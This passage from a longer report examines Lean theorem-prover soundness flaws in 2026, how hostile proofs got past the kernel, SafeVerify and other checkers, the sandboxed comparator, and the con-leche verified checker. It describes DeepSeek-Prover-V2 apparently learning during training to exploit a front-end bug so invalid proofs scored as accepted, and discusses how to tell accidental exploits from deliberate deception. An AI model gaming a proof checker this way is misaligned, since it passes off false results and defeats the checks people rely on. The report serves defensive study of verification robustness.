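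Copying the official checker's code is a reasonable way to build one that agrees with it on difficult cases, and it suited Carneiro's plan to prove the kernel's methods correct. His proof did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura expects that finishing that part would have exposed the bug. But until somebody completes such a proof, a copy gives little protection against mistakes in the original.

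The bug has since become a standard test. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 entries reject the reduced proof of False, including the current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. One declines the test and one crashes. The two that accept the proof are the old version 4.28.0 of the official kernel and an entry that reads the file without checking anything.

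### Did independent checking work?

For Kumar's file, at least, the dates support de Moura's view that independent checking still works if both programs are up to date. The Lean developers have acted on this view by running nanoda by default on their public comparator website and tracking nanoda's updates daily.

However, running the current versions was enough protection on July 25 only because Chen had already found the nanoda bug. The official kernel's bug had gone unfixed for months, and while the nanoda bug was also unfixed, a user with the latest version of both programs could have accepted a proof like Kumar's. Updating protects users from reported bugs, but an attacker who finds two new bugs and keeps them secret can still combine them if one leaves enough freedom to trigger the other in the same proof.

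Paulson reads the incident much more harshly. He compares storing proof terms for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't work either. He wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a prover's own kernel. Selsam's first round, which de Moura reported two days later, partly counters this, because nanoda caught every mistake. Those mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from someone trying to pass off a false theorem as true, but they show that a second checker can catch what the official kernel misses. But nanoda was later found to share one of the official kernel's mistakes, so one bug can be enough for a bad proof to pass both checkers.

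It remains unclear how the AI model arrived at the combination of bugs. Kumar believes the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, it only needed to find one new bug and pair it with a published one. Attackers routinely exploit published bugs in software that people haven't updated, and the defense is to update quickly.

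If the model had not seen the report, it found mistakes in two separately written programs and exploited both with a single expression. Updating the checkers would be a much weaker defense against a system that can do this repeatedly. Breitner suggests that the discoveries came close together because models had recently become strong enough to find this kind of bug. His explanation doesn't require the model to have read the report, and it fits the run of AI-discovered bugs that followed in August. But the model could still have read it, and the public accounts don't establish whether it did.

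### The proposal to restrict metaprogramming

Some people responded to the incident by proposing that Lean remove or restrict metaprogramming, arguing that nobody could have written the attack without it. A metaprogram is a program, written in Lean, that constructs Lean definitions and proofs. Every tactic is one, and mathematicians also use metaprograms to add their own notation. Kumar's faulty definition had to come from a metaprogram that sent it directly to the kernel, because if someone writes the same definition as ordinary Lean text, the elaborator checks the phantom argument and reports an error.

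De Moura calls this "misguided". The elaborator is untrusted by design, so Lean's soundness can't depend on the elaborator refusing to build a bad term. An attacker can also bypass it by writing Lean's compiled files directly or changing the computer's memory while Lean runs. The kernel therefore has to reject ill-typed definitions itself, in its own process, wherever they come from.

His reply is convincing about where soundness has to come from. A restriction in Lean's language applies only to work submitted in that language, and an export file is plain data that any program can write. Restricting metaprogramming would also seriously hamper honest users, since much of Mathlib's automation depends on it. It would hamper reviewers too, who can use metaprograms to convert each definition in a suspicious proof back into ordinary text and see which ones the elaborator refuses, as it does Kumar's.

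Someone who collects proofs from an AI system could still benefit from a narrower restriction. They could accept only source text that defines no metaprograms, and compile it themselves with tactics from a trusted library. This would have blocked Kumar's proof and the bugs from Selsam's first round. The restriction would need careful enforcement, because a Lean file can change how Lean reads the rest of the file. It would also reject valid proofs that define their own tactics, and it would not protect against kernel bugs that ordinary source text can trigger.

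## Accepted "proofs" that used flaws outside the kernel

Lean can show a false theorem as proved even if its kernel checks the logic correctly, because other parts of the system can give the kernel a false assumption or change what the user sees. In September 2026, five days after Anthropic published its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" a few lines long. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows it in Lean 4.33.1, beside the blue check marks that normally mean Lean has accepted a theorem.

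### The string function behind the few-line proof

The flaw was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a text. Lean has a logical definition of this function for use in proofs and fast compiled code for running programs. The two should always give the same result, but for a one-byte piece at an enormous position, far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the entire original.

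Such a disagreement can affect a proof that uses native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom. The few-line proof used ordinary evaluation to show that the piece was empty and native evaluation to show that it wasn't. Any statement follows from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Trail of Bits stresses that this is not a soundness bug in the kernel. The kernel received a false axiom and correctly derived a false conclusion from it. Readers can detect the trick by printing Lean's list of axioms for the theorem, which contains the three standard axioms and a fourth for the native evaluation, but they can't detect it from the check marks alone. According to The Lean Language Reference, Lean has added a separate axiom for each such computation since version 4.29.0, instead of the single `Lean.trustCompiler` entry.

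The company found the flaw while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. A contributor, hargoniX, proposed a fix for a memory error in the function about 90 minutes after the company reported the problem, and the Lean team merged the fix about three hours after the report. Another contributor, Rob23oba, removed the remaining disagreement between the two versions five days after the report. The fixes first appeared in a test release on August 10 (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0-rc1*, 2026). Stable releases had the flaw up to version 4.33.1 and got the fixes on September 14 with version 4.34.0 (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026).

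### A malformed number, a stray variable and a memory overflow

Printing the axioms would not have exposed an earlier false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, placed an object in memory that Lean treated as a natural number, although it wasn't a valid one. The kernel has built-in shortcuts for arithmetic, which led it to accept proofs that, for one particular N, the object was neither at most N nor greater than N. This is impossible for a natural number. The axiom list for the resulting theorem contained only one axiom, a standard one.

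Hanson's proof also passed two tools that people used to recheck Lean proofs. One, lean4checker, reads the compiled files that Lean saves when it builds a project and sends their contents through the kernel again. The other, SafeVerify, also compares the theorem with a reference file. Both load the compiled files directly into memory, so they loaded the malformed number too. SafeVerify was supposed to ban definitions that Lean marks as unsafe, but it looked for them only after a step that left them out. Its developer released a fix within six hours. Hanson thought the trick could in principle have won bounties on TheoremMarketplace, a website that offered rewards for proofs, but the site's creator replied that it used only play money.

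Patrick Hulin's July bug was in the kernel, but an attacker needed hostile code outside the kernel to use it. A variable in a proof can stand for something introduced earlier, as in "let n be a number". A finished declaration must not contain a variable whose introduction is missing, because nothing determines what it stands for. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. A metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could therefore get a proof of False accepted. The developers did not regard the bug as a new line of attack, since The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that such a program already has "other, blunter, ways" to get bad proofs accepted.

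The case from April 2026 involved no false proof. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program, and had proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how a Claude agent tested the program. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it believed to be correct. Over about 19 hours, the agent's tools ran the program on more than 105 million inputs.

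They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found a way to crash the unverified part that reads archive files, and a memory error in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean 4 so far. If a program tried to read an extremely large amount of data, the runtime's calculation of the space needed overflowed and gave a small number. The runtime then reserved only a few bytes, and the incoming data could overwrite adjacent memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records the fix on April 14, along with checks that turn similar overflows into crashes.

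The theorems about lean-zip were still valid, but they described the running program only if the runtime worked. Nobody reported a proof of False that used the April overflow, but one was reported for the reference-count bug that Selsam found in the same runtime in August.

### Building a Lean file runs its author's code

Lean has to run code from the files it builds. Tactics and other metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel and share its memory, so a file can interfere with the program that reports whether the file is correct.

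*PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023) describes a short metaprogram that adds a "proof" of False directly to Lean's environment, the collection of everything Lean has accepted so far, without sending it to the kernel. Lean doesn't recheck what is already in the environment. Kevin Buzzard then had Lean list the axioms used by a theorem based on this entry, and the list was empty. He wondered what would happen if he finished his own proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and someone accused him of cheating in this way.

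Mario Carneiro had known about the trick for some time. He doesn't call it a soundness bug, because it bypasses the kernel's check and doesn't affect the logic. In Lean 3, users could change the environment only through a fixed set of C++ functions, whereas in Lean 4 it is ordinary Lean data that any metaprogram can build. An author can even change what the command for listing axioms does. Joachim Breitner added that code with free access to the computer could replace the kernel with a tampered copy. Eric Wieser pointed out that even an honest author might use a badly written tool that adds results without sending them to the kernel.

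By the next day, another Lean developer had a prototype that sent everything in the environment through the kernel again, and it caught Limperg's trick. Lean4checker works on the same principle. Rechecking catches a result that skipped the kernel, but it missed Hanson's malformed number because the rechecking program loaded a file that hostile code had influenced.

Henrik Böving, who works on the comparator, considers the number a "red herring". He expects someone with enough skill could achieve the same effect by building a compiled file by hand, and he doesn't think a kernel can guard against everything that might be in its memory. He suspects that Rocq's kernel has a similar weakness, since it also assumes its data is well formed.

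### How the comparator separates a proof from its author's code

The Lean FRO developed the comparator for the AIMO competitions, which needed a trustworthy way to judge Lean proofs by language models. According to Lean's *Comparator*, a check proceeds as follows:

1. The user writes a challenge file containing the statement, with the proof left blank, and lists the axioms they will accept, normally the three standard ones. The other party supplies a solution file with the same statement and a proof.
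2. The comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, where code can read the computer's files but can write only to the project's build folder and the system's device folder. It then runs an exporter in a sandbox to turn the result into an export file.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It compares the two exports and confirms that every definition the statement uses is the same in both. A solution that changed the meaning of "+" in the statement would fail here.
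5. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It sends the exported solution through the official kernel, in a process where the other party's code has never run. If the user has enabled nanoda, that checks the solution too.

An export file is inert data. *Export format*, written for checker developers, describes exporting as "a complete exit from the Lean ecosystem".

A hostile solution could take control of the exporter inside the sandbox and make it write a different file. If that file contains a valid proof of the trusted statement, the user still has what they asked for. If it doesn't, the attacker also needs a bug in the kernel or the comparator to get it accepted.

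The protection depends on the user running the comparator before compiling the solution. Otherwise, the solution's code runs outside the sandbox and could alter the challenge file, and the comparator would then check a statement that the user never wrote. Opening the solution in an editor that runs Lean has the same risk, so someone who wants to look at an untrusted proof should first check it with the comparator or open it in a sandbox.

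### What the comparator stops and what it still trusts

With the usual settings, the comparator would stop all three routes to a false proof. The few-line proof from Trail of Bits would fail because the axiom from native evaluation is not on the permitted list. In Hanson's case, the exporter wrote the malformed number as the ordinary number 4,294,967,296, and the kernel then rejected the proof. Hulin's bug required hostile code beside the kernel, which the comparator doesn't allow.

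The comparator gives less protection against errors in the runtime, because it is itself a Lean program. An export file probably could not have triggered the April overflow, which required a request for an extremely large read. But a specially built proof could trigger Selsam's reference-count bug. Nanoda was safe from that bug, but the sample settings in the comparator's documentation leave nanoda switched off. Exploits of bugs like the one behind the Collatz disproof also survive the export, so without nanoda the user depends entirely on the official kernel to reject them.

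The sandbox is another possible weak point. The recommended command includes a safeguard against a known sandbox vulnerability, which Lean's developers expect Linux 7.1 to fix. Böving has also said he is uneasy about letting untrusted code write to the device folder, and he has invited suggestions for tighter limits. A user who doesn't trust the sandbox can get a finished build folder from elsewhere, so that the comparator doesn't need to build the solution.

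A challenge can leave a definition blank for the solution to fill in, for example when the question is whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The solution then has to supply an answer A and prove that the hypothesis holds exactly when A does. But it could define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the proof valid but trivial. The comparator would accept this proof, so its documentation requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for every challenge of this kind.

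An early version of the guidance in The Lean Language Reference said that the comparator should be necessary only in "high risk scenarios", such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. A later version added "unaligned AI" to these examples. The reference now recommends always using the comparator if a proof might be malicious, including any unreviewed proof written by AI.

Faster, weaker checks remain in use because running proofs in isolation takes time. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation for one of the company's checking tools, says that the tool trusts the Lean environment so that it can handle many proofs, and warns that a creative adversary could use metaprogramming to fool the tool. Axiom doesn't expect to change this and directs people with untrusted code to slower tools that run proofs in isolation.

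### Can developers make provers robust against hostile authors?

The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns against relying on formal proof to keep AI systems honest, and it includes examples from provers other than Lean. ACL2, an older prover, lets a file run arbitrary Lisp code after a declaration that makes the user responsible for soundness, and the essay uses this to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. The public bug tracker for Agda, another proof assistant, had 83 issues labeled as proofs of False, nine of them still open.

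The usual defense is that colleagues read risky code carefully, but according to the essay, the colleague may now be an AI that tends to reward hack, which means passing a test without doing the intended work. A proof can also be valid but useless for its purpose. If someone needs a proof from which they can extract an algorithm, an AI can use the axiom of choice to prove that a solution exists without giving a way to compute one.

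One commenter on the essay blames Lean's weakness on a lack of effort by its developers and sees no fundamental difficulty in fixing it. The commenter praises the developers but thinks this work has not been their top priority, and would like companies that translate mathematics into Lean to take it on. Theorem provers already seem closer to robust than other systems, so improving them looks like a promising approach for anyone who needs a robust system to train AI against. The essay takes a similar position and names "hardened proof cores" as part of the solution.

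The comparator is good evidence for the commenter's view in cases where the danger comes from running code during a build. A sandbox and an inert file stop Limperg's and Hanson's tricks without any change to the kernel. But Böving thinks everyday Lean's weaknesses against hostile users are systemic and "likely unfixable or very hard to fix". He describes everyday Lean as a fast path that assumes a well-meaning user, and separate checkers as the answer for everyone else. The developers have therefore provided a robust way to check whether a proof is valid, but the check marks in the editor are still easy to fake.

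The commenter, who knew of no holes in the kernel, was too optimistic about it. Some of the bugs from the summer of 2026 could get past the comparator, because isolation doesn't help when the kernel itself wrongly accepts plain data.

In the discussion of Hanson's proof, Vlad Tsyrklevich asked who besides AI companies cares whether someone can cheat a proof checker. He was more worried about attacks on people's own computers, because reading a proof properly in Lean means running it, and an attacker who compromised a trusted Mathlib reviewer could reach many others. Böving agreed that this was a fair concern and thought a sandbox for the whole editor might eventually come. But he thought making one that works on every operating system would take much more engineering than isolating a few fixed steps on a Linux machine.

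## Whether AI systems exploit provers without being asked

The bug searches of 2026 established that AI systems can find ways to prove False when told to look. People often confuse this with two other claims. The first is that training can teach a system to use a checker's bug that it first hit by accident, because accepted proofs earn a reward. A case from 2025 supports this fairly well. The second is that a system knowingly presents a false proof as true to deceive the people who rely on it. There is no well-documented case of this with a theorem prover.

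### How training can turn an accident into a habit

Many AI provers learn by reinforcement learning. The model writes many proofs, a program checks them, and training makes proofs like the accepted ones more likely. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems. A proof scored 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 otherwise, and training favored proofs that scored higher than others for the same theorem.

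Suppose a theorem is too hard for the model, but the checker accepts one of its 32 attempts because of a bug. The average score is 1/32, so this attempt scores 31/32 above average. On an easier theorem where half of the attempts succeed, an accepted proof scores only 1/2 above average. An accidental exploit therefore scores furthest above average where valid proofs are rare, and the score doesn't distinguish it from a valid proof.

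The large number of attempts also makes rare accidents likely. At 8,192 proofs per round, a trick that the model hits by chance once in a million proofs will turn up about once every 122 rounds. A trick that needs several precise and unusual steps may never turn up by chance.

### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 case

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 came out on April 30, 2025, in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model solved a record 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formal problems from an undergraduate competition. The smaller model solved 13 problems that the larger one had not. Ren and colleagues presented this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and noted that the smaller model often used certain functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, while the larger one did not.

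The next day Wang Jingting pointed out on the Lean forum, in the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), that the two printed examples of this skill didn't seem to prove anything. Both used `apply?`, a command that searches the library for lemmas that might help someone who is still working on a proof. If it finds nothing that completes the proof, it fills the gap with the same placeholder as `sorry`, and Lean normally warns the user. In Lean 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, a bug could suppress the warning and also keep the theorem from reaching the kernel. DeepSeek's checking program apparently relied on Lean's warnings, so it counted these proofs as correct.

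Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counts at least three bad proofs, the two from PutnamBench and one from miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems. He explains that the bug was in Lean's front end, not its kernel, and that newer versions had already fixed it. Building the files would not have revealed the problem. Running lean4checker alone would not have revealed it either, because the theorem was missing from the compiled file. Asking Lean for the theorem's axioms would have worked, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. SafeVerify caught the miniF2F proof because it could not find the theorem.

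Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, confirm the three bad proofs but say the bug affected versions before 4.20.0. Forum members found it only in versions up to 4.12.0. While investigating, the forum members also found a separate bug in version 4.19.0's command for listing axioms, so the paper's later version number may come from treating the two bugs as one.

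Forum members disagreed about whether the model had exploited the bug or stumbled into it. One of them, Zhu, first attributed much of it to coincidence. He changed his mind after discovering that the functions for cardinal numbers, which the smaller model had used "completely out of the blue", helped trigger the bug. This is the best evidence of exploitation in the case, because the functions contributed little to the mathematics but helped the proofs get past the checker. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, had never seen `apply?` in its proofs, although he believed both versions used the same checking method.

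Rute raised a good objection, that a model that had found such a trick could have used it to solve everything. Only one of the 439 published miniF2F proofs contained `apply?`. Another member replied that training had probably not gone on long enough for the model to use the trick widely. The low number fits a partly learned habit better than a deliberate plan to maximize reward.

### What happened to the scores

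| Result | First reported | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, test problems | 217 of 244 | Unchanged |
| miniF2F, validation problems | 222 of 244 | 221 of 244 |
| PutnamBench, larger model | 49 of 658 | 47 of 657 |
| PutnamBench, extra problems from the smaller model | 13 | DeepSeek acknowledged that several relied on the bug |

George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, ran the larger model's 49 proofs through SafeVerify, and all of them passed, so the bug had no effect on DeepSeek's main results. He reported in June 2025 that the score had still dropped to 47 because two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, later audited the 438 miniF2F proofs that remained in the public release and found no missing proofs among them.

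DeepSeek revised its paper in July 2025. According to forum members, DeepSeek admits in the new version that the smaller model used the bug and says that the larger model's outputs show no sign of this. One member doubted the claim about the larger model because the bad miniF2F proof had disappeared from a table of that model's results. But according to the table's original caption, the validation results came from an earlier stage of training, in which a small prover worked on pieces of the harder problems, so the bad proof may well have come from that stage. If so, it was probably used to train later models, since DeepSeek added accepted proofs from that stage to their training data.

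### A habit that persisted

The smaller model still produces such proofs. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran it on PutnamBench without further training and checked the axioms behind every proof that compiled. They discarded four apparent successes with 32 attempts per problem and eight with 128, because these proofs depended on a missing proof even though they didn't contain the word `sorry`. When they used a search procedure that favors promising approaches, the numbers rose to 11 and 19. A search that rewards acceptance might steer the model toward this exploit, but Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search.

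Nobody asked the model to cheat in this experiment, and it received no new training, so it already had the tendency to cheat. This would be expected if its original training had reinforced cheating.

The model may also have learned to exploit badly written problems. Rute and Zhu (2025) discuss a miniF2F problem whose formal statement was faulty. DeepSeek's model proved it by deriving a contradiction from the assumptions. Such a proof is valid, and looking for contradictory assumptions is an ordinary mathematical technique, so this is weak evidence of cheating, but it earns the same reward as solving the intended problem. Rute also recalled an earlier and simpler case, in which Graph2Tac, a prover he had worked on, found an axiom of False that nobody had thought to exclude.

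Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained in this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". This claim goes further than the public evidence, most of which concerns one family of models and one fairly accessible bug. *LeanTree* (2025) says only that the smaller model might have learned the exploit. Rute wrote in December 2025 that AI systems had so far rarely used Lean's quirks to make a proof look believable.

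A participant in Rute's thread on the DeepSeek results advised laboratories to use the safest possible proof checking during training, even if it is slower. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the same. This would remove the reward for exploiting bugs in Lean's front end, but not for exploits that also get past the strict checker, and people would find those exploits harder to notice.

### Conflicting accounts from Lean's developers

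In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura said that AI companies' systems sometimes try to cheat by exploiting implementation bugs. On December 3, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, called it a "theoretical" worry that agents might choose to exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. He had not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked, only "publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky.

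The two statements may describe different things. De Moura was talking about systems at AI companies, where most training is not public, and "implementation bugs" could include faults in Lean's front end or in a company's own checking program. Breitner was describing what he had seen himself, in a passage about bugs in the kernel and other checkers. If his statement covers all of Lean, the DeepSeek case seems to be an exception, unless "try" implies that the model knew what it was doing. If it covers only the kernel and other checkers, both statements can be right. Models have picked up shallow tricks in training, but nobody has publicly documented a model trying on its own to defeat a kernel.

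Daniel Selsam was deliberately searching for the bugs that OpenAI reported in the summer, but Max, one of two people who made a public bet on the subject in September 2026, wonders whether some of them were first discovered when a model cheated in training. There is no public answer to this question.

### The September 2026 wager

Max has about eight years' experience with formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check software, and also works in cybersecurity. Thomas writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. They bet $256, which the loser will pay to a charity of the winner's choice. Max wins if all of the following happen within a year of the announcement:

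- Someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof.
- People discuss it on the Lean forum, for example because it claims a significant result, and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining it.
- It still takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed, because of either a subtly wrong statement or a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean, broadly understood.
- The proof passes the comparator.

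Max expects AI companies to train heavily on theorem proving, because a program can grade every answer and a lot of money is behind the next advance in capabilities. Reinforcement learning has consistently produced models that cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean should be different. He thinks the only question is whether the cheating will get past experts. He has learned from working in security that no system is certain to be safe. He cites Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by exploiting the physics of the chip, and suggests that an innocent-looking tactic might one day corrupt memory in a comparable way. Recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their sandboxes have also convinced him that agents trained this way will sometimes misbehave deliberately.

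Thomas agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs, and he expects capable models to cheat. But he is betting that Lean's users will catch them within two days, for several reasons:

- Metaprograms let people inspect a proof from many angles, and an exploit that fools the kernel tends to break under some other test. The bad definition in the Collatz disproof, for instance, causes an error when someone tries to examine it in the editor.
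- Code that interferes with Lean's normal processing has to call certain distinctive functions, which a simple text search can often find.
- An exploit of a kernel bug has to pass through the export file, which experts can load into a fresh copy of Lean and study safely.
- Lean is finite, and its community collectively understands almost all of it, so there are only so many places to hide something.

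He worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, since a model can easily write 100 million lines. He says he has given less thought to faulty statements on the trusted side, where the comparator cannot help.

Thomas's argument is strong once people know that something is wrong, but weaker when a proof's theorem is plausible and nobody has a reason to look for a flaw. Even the Collatz disproof, which reviewers quickly recognized as bogus, took three days to reach Lean's developers. But many of Thomas's tests can run automatically on every definition, so they can still work on a long proof.

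Both men say a win for Max would be a sign of serious misalignment (a model's behavior departing badly from what its developers intend) and of an urgent need to strengthen Lean. The bet's terms don't quite support the first conclusion, because Max could win through an honest mistake in a formal statement or an exploit that a person had asked a model to write. A win for Thomas would also be inconclusive, because a false proof counts only if someone recognizes it as false before the deadline.

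The bet runs until September 2027. The most prominent AI-written proof since it began, November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, turned out to be correct, so it did not test how quickly experts would find a flaw. Breitner's remarks in December suggest that he had not seen an unprompted exploit that might settle the bet.

### Evidence that could distinguish accident, habit and deception

If exploits are accidents, they should appear at a low and roughly constant rate throughout training. If training reinforces them, the rate should rise from one saved version of the model to the next, and rise less in a second model trained with a stricter checker. The model should also keep trying the exploits where they no longer work, such as in a version of Lean with the bug fixed. DeepSeek could have tested much of this with its own records, but outsiders have only the finished models and some of the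 proofs.

Evidence of deception has to concern whether the model can tell that a proof is invalid and how it behaves when people might catch it. A model would be suspect if it could reliably identify a proof as invalid when someone else submitted it, but presented the same proof as valid when submitting it as its own. It would be more suspect if it used the exploit only when the information it had suggested that nobody would run a second checker, or if it added misleading comments to steer reviewers away from the faulty step. Written reasoning that described the bug and a plan to conceal it would be stronger evidence still, though such reasoning need not reflect how the model reached its answer.

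The DeepSeek case offers little of this. The smaller model produced its 13 extra solutions in a mode that writes code without first setting out its reasoning, so there is no record of a plan. The suspicious command was in plain view, and a reader noticed it within a day. One forum participant said that a model trained in this way will use an exploit because "as far as it is concerned it is outputting correct proofs".

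The kind of bug also affects how likely it is that a model exploited it by accident. A model can easily type `apply?` by chance, since people use it all the time. If a model produced something as intricate as the Collatz disproof without being asked, and without having seen a report of the bugs, that would suggest it had searched for a weakness rather than hit on one by accident. It would not show that the model meant to deceive anyone, because a model that assumes its only task is to get a proof accepted might search in the same way and report it openly.

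## Checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness

Lean's developers fixed the kernel bugs of summer 2026 one at a time, as people found them, and nobody knows how many remain. A verified checker could rule out all such bugs at once, because it comes with a formal proof that, under stated assumptions, it accepts no false theorem. Breitner calls a verified checker the real fix. The prover Candle already had such a proof, but Lean had no verified checker until autumn 2026, when Breitner and Claude produced con-leche. Lean users chose con-leche in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

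### What con-leche's theorem guarantees

An environment is everything a checker has accepted so far, including definitions, axioms and theorems. According to de Moura, every environment that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, along the lines of a model that Mario Carneiro worked out for Lean's logic. A model gives each expression a meaning as a set, in such a way that all the rules of the logic hold. If an environment has a model, it cannot contain a proof of False, for the following reasons:

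1. Every type stands for a set. The type of natural numbers stands for {0, 1, 2, ...}, and the type of functions from A to B stands for the set of all functions from A's set to B's set.
2. A proposition stands for a set with at most one element, since Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal. A true proposition has one element and a false one has none, so False stands for the empty set.
3. An expression stands for a member of its type's set. A proof of a proposition therefore stands for a member of that proposition's set.
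4. A proof of False would stand for a member of the empty set, which has no members.

It remains to show that con-leche accepts only environments that have a model. A proof of this kind starts from the empty environment and shows that no step of the program can invalidate the model. Here [e] means the set that an expression e stands for. Whenever the checker infers that e has type t, [e] must be a member of [t]. Whenever it treats e and e′ as equal, [e] and [e′] must be the same set. Whenever it accepts a new data type, there must be a set that behaves as the type's constructors and recursor require. If these conditions hold, each accepted declaration extends the model, however long the file is.

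The forbidden type B from the discussion of the positivity rule shows how a bug would block such a proof. B's only constructor builds a value from any function that turns values of B into proofs of False, so B's set needs one element for every function from itself to the empty set. If B's set is empty, there is exactly one such function, so the set needs one element. If it isn't empty, there are no such functions, so it has to be empty. No set can therefore represent B, and nobody could prove the theorem for a checker that accepts it. The bug behind the Collatz disproof would have caused a similar problem, because nothing guarantees that an expression the kernel never checked stands for a member of the right set.

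The theorem covers mistakes in Lean's logic as well as programming mistakes. Breitner reports that some people worried about the logic of nested inductive types. He thought these worries were exaggerated because the difficult part was the bookkeeping in the code, but a model rules out inconsistency for every definition con-leche accepts. Con-leche must therefore also reject an added axiom such as 2 = 3, which is false in the model.

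However, the theorem does not guarantee that con-leche accepts valid proofs. A program that rejected every file would also satisfy the theorem, so people still need to test whether the checker is useful.

### Why the proof has to assume something

The correctness proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. More work could not make the proof free of such assumptions, because of Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. By this theorem, a consistent system of axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The argument, in outline, is:

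1. In such a system one can write a sentence G that amounts to "this system contains no proof of G".
2. Suppose the system proves G. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so the system can also prove that a proof of G exists. This contradicts G, and the system is inconsistent.
3. If the system is consistent, it therefore has no proof of G, which is exactly what G claims. So consistency implies G.
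4. The system is strong enough to carry out this reasoning itself. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

Suppose Claude had proved in Lean, with no extra assumption, that con-leche never accepts a proof of False. Con-leche handles essentially all of Lean's logic, so this would in effect prove in Lean that Lean is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean would then be inconsistent. The proof would also be worthless as evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

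One way around this is to verify a weaker checker. Lean's logic should be able to prove that a version of itself with, say, only five universe levels is consistent. But a checker for that version would reject some proofs that the full logic allows, and its users would still have to trust the full logic, because the consistency proof depends on it.

The assumption is a minor drawback in practice, since a contradiction in a set theory of this kind would affect much more of mathematics than Lean. Programming mistakes in kernels, by contrast, were found several times a month in summer 2026.

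### From an abandoned checker to con-leche

Carneiro's project to verify lean4lean had been running for years and wasn't finished, and Breitner wondered whether there was a faster route. On July 30, two days after Gopinathan reported the Collatz bug, Breitner explained his first idea to Claude. He wanted a checker that would justify every step in a simpler logic, so that people could rely on each proof it accepted even if nobody had verified the checker as a whole.

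Claude started from nanoda's code and added a small proof system for set theory, built in the LCF style, in which only a few trusted functions can create a theorem. When the checker simplified e to e′, it had to produce a set-theoretic proof that [e] = [e′], and when it found that e had type t, it had to prove that [e] is a member of [t]. If a bug elsewhere in the checker led to a bad step, the small proof system would reject it.

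After a few weeks this checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner concluded that it would never be fast enough for practical use. Building all the set-theoretic statements and passing them around took a lot of extra work. The checker also had to work out the types again each time it was about to apply a function to an argument and replace the expression with the result. It might already know that the whole expression stands for, say, a number, but in set theory this doesn't establish that the function is a function or that the argument is in its domain. Many textbooks let a meaningless application stand for some default value, which could happen to be a number. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax", because the checker presumably needed it only to build the proofs, not to get the right answer.

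He abandoned the program but kept a by-product, the tool lean-inductive-models, which he announced on August 17. It rebuilds any inductive type from a few basic ones: equality, quotients, a type with a single element, pairs and the natural numbers. For example, a list of numbers can be represented as a length n together with a function that gives the entry at each of the n positions. The tool also proves, as ordinary Lean theorems, that the rebuilt type obeys the computation rules of the original. Anyone verifying a checker can use such constructions to reduce the part of the logic where the Collatz bug occurred to a few simple cases.

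Con-leche is a verified checker in the full sense. Its proof covers every run of the program, so the program doesn't have to construct set-theoretic proofs while it runs. According to de Moura, Claude's Fable and Opus models wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's "heavy supervision". On October 15, 11 weeks after Breitner gave the first instructions for the abandoned checker, de Moura announced that Con-leche was part of Lean's standard distribution.

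### Speed and coverage

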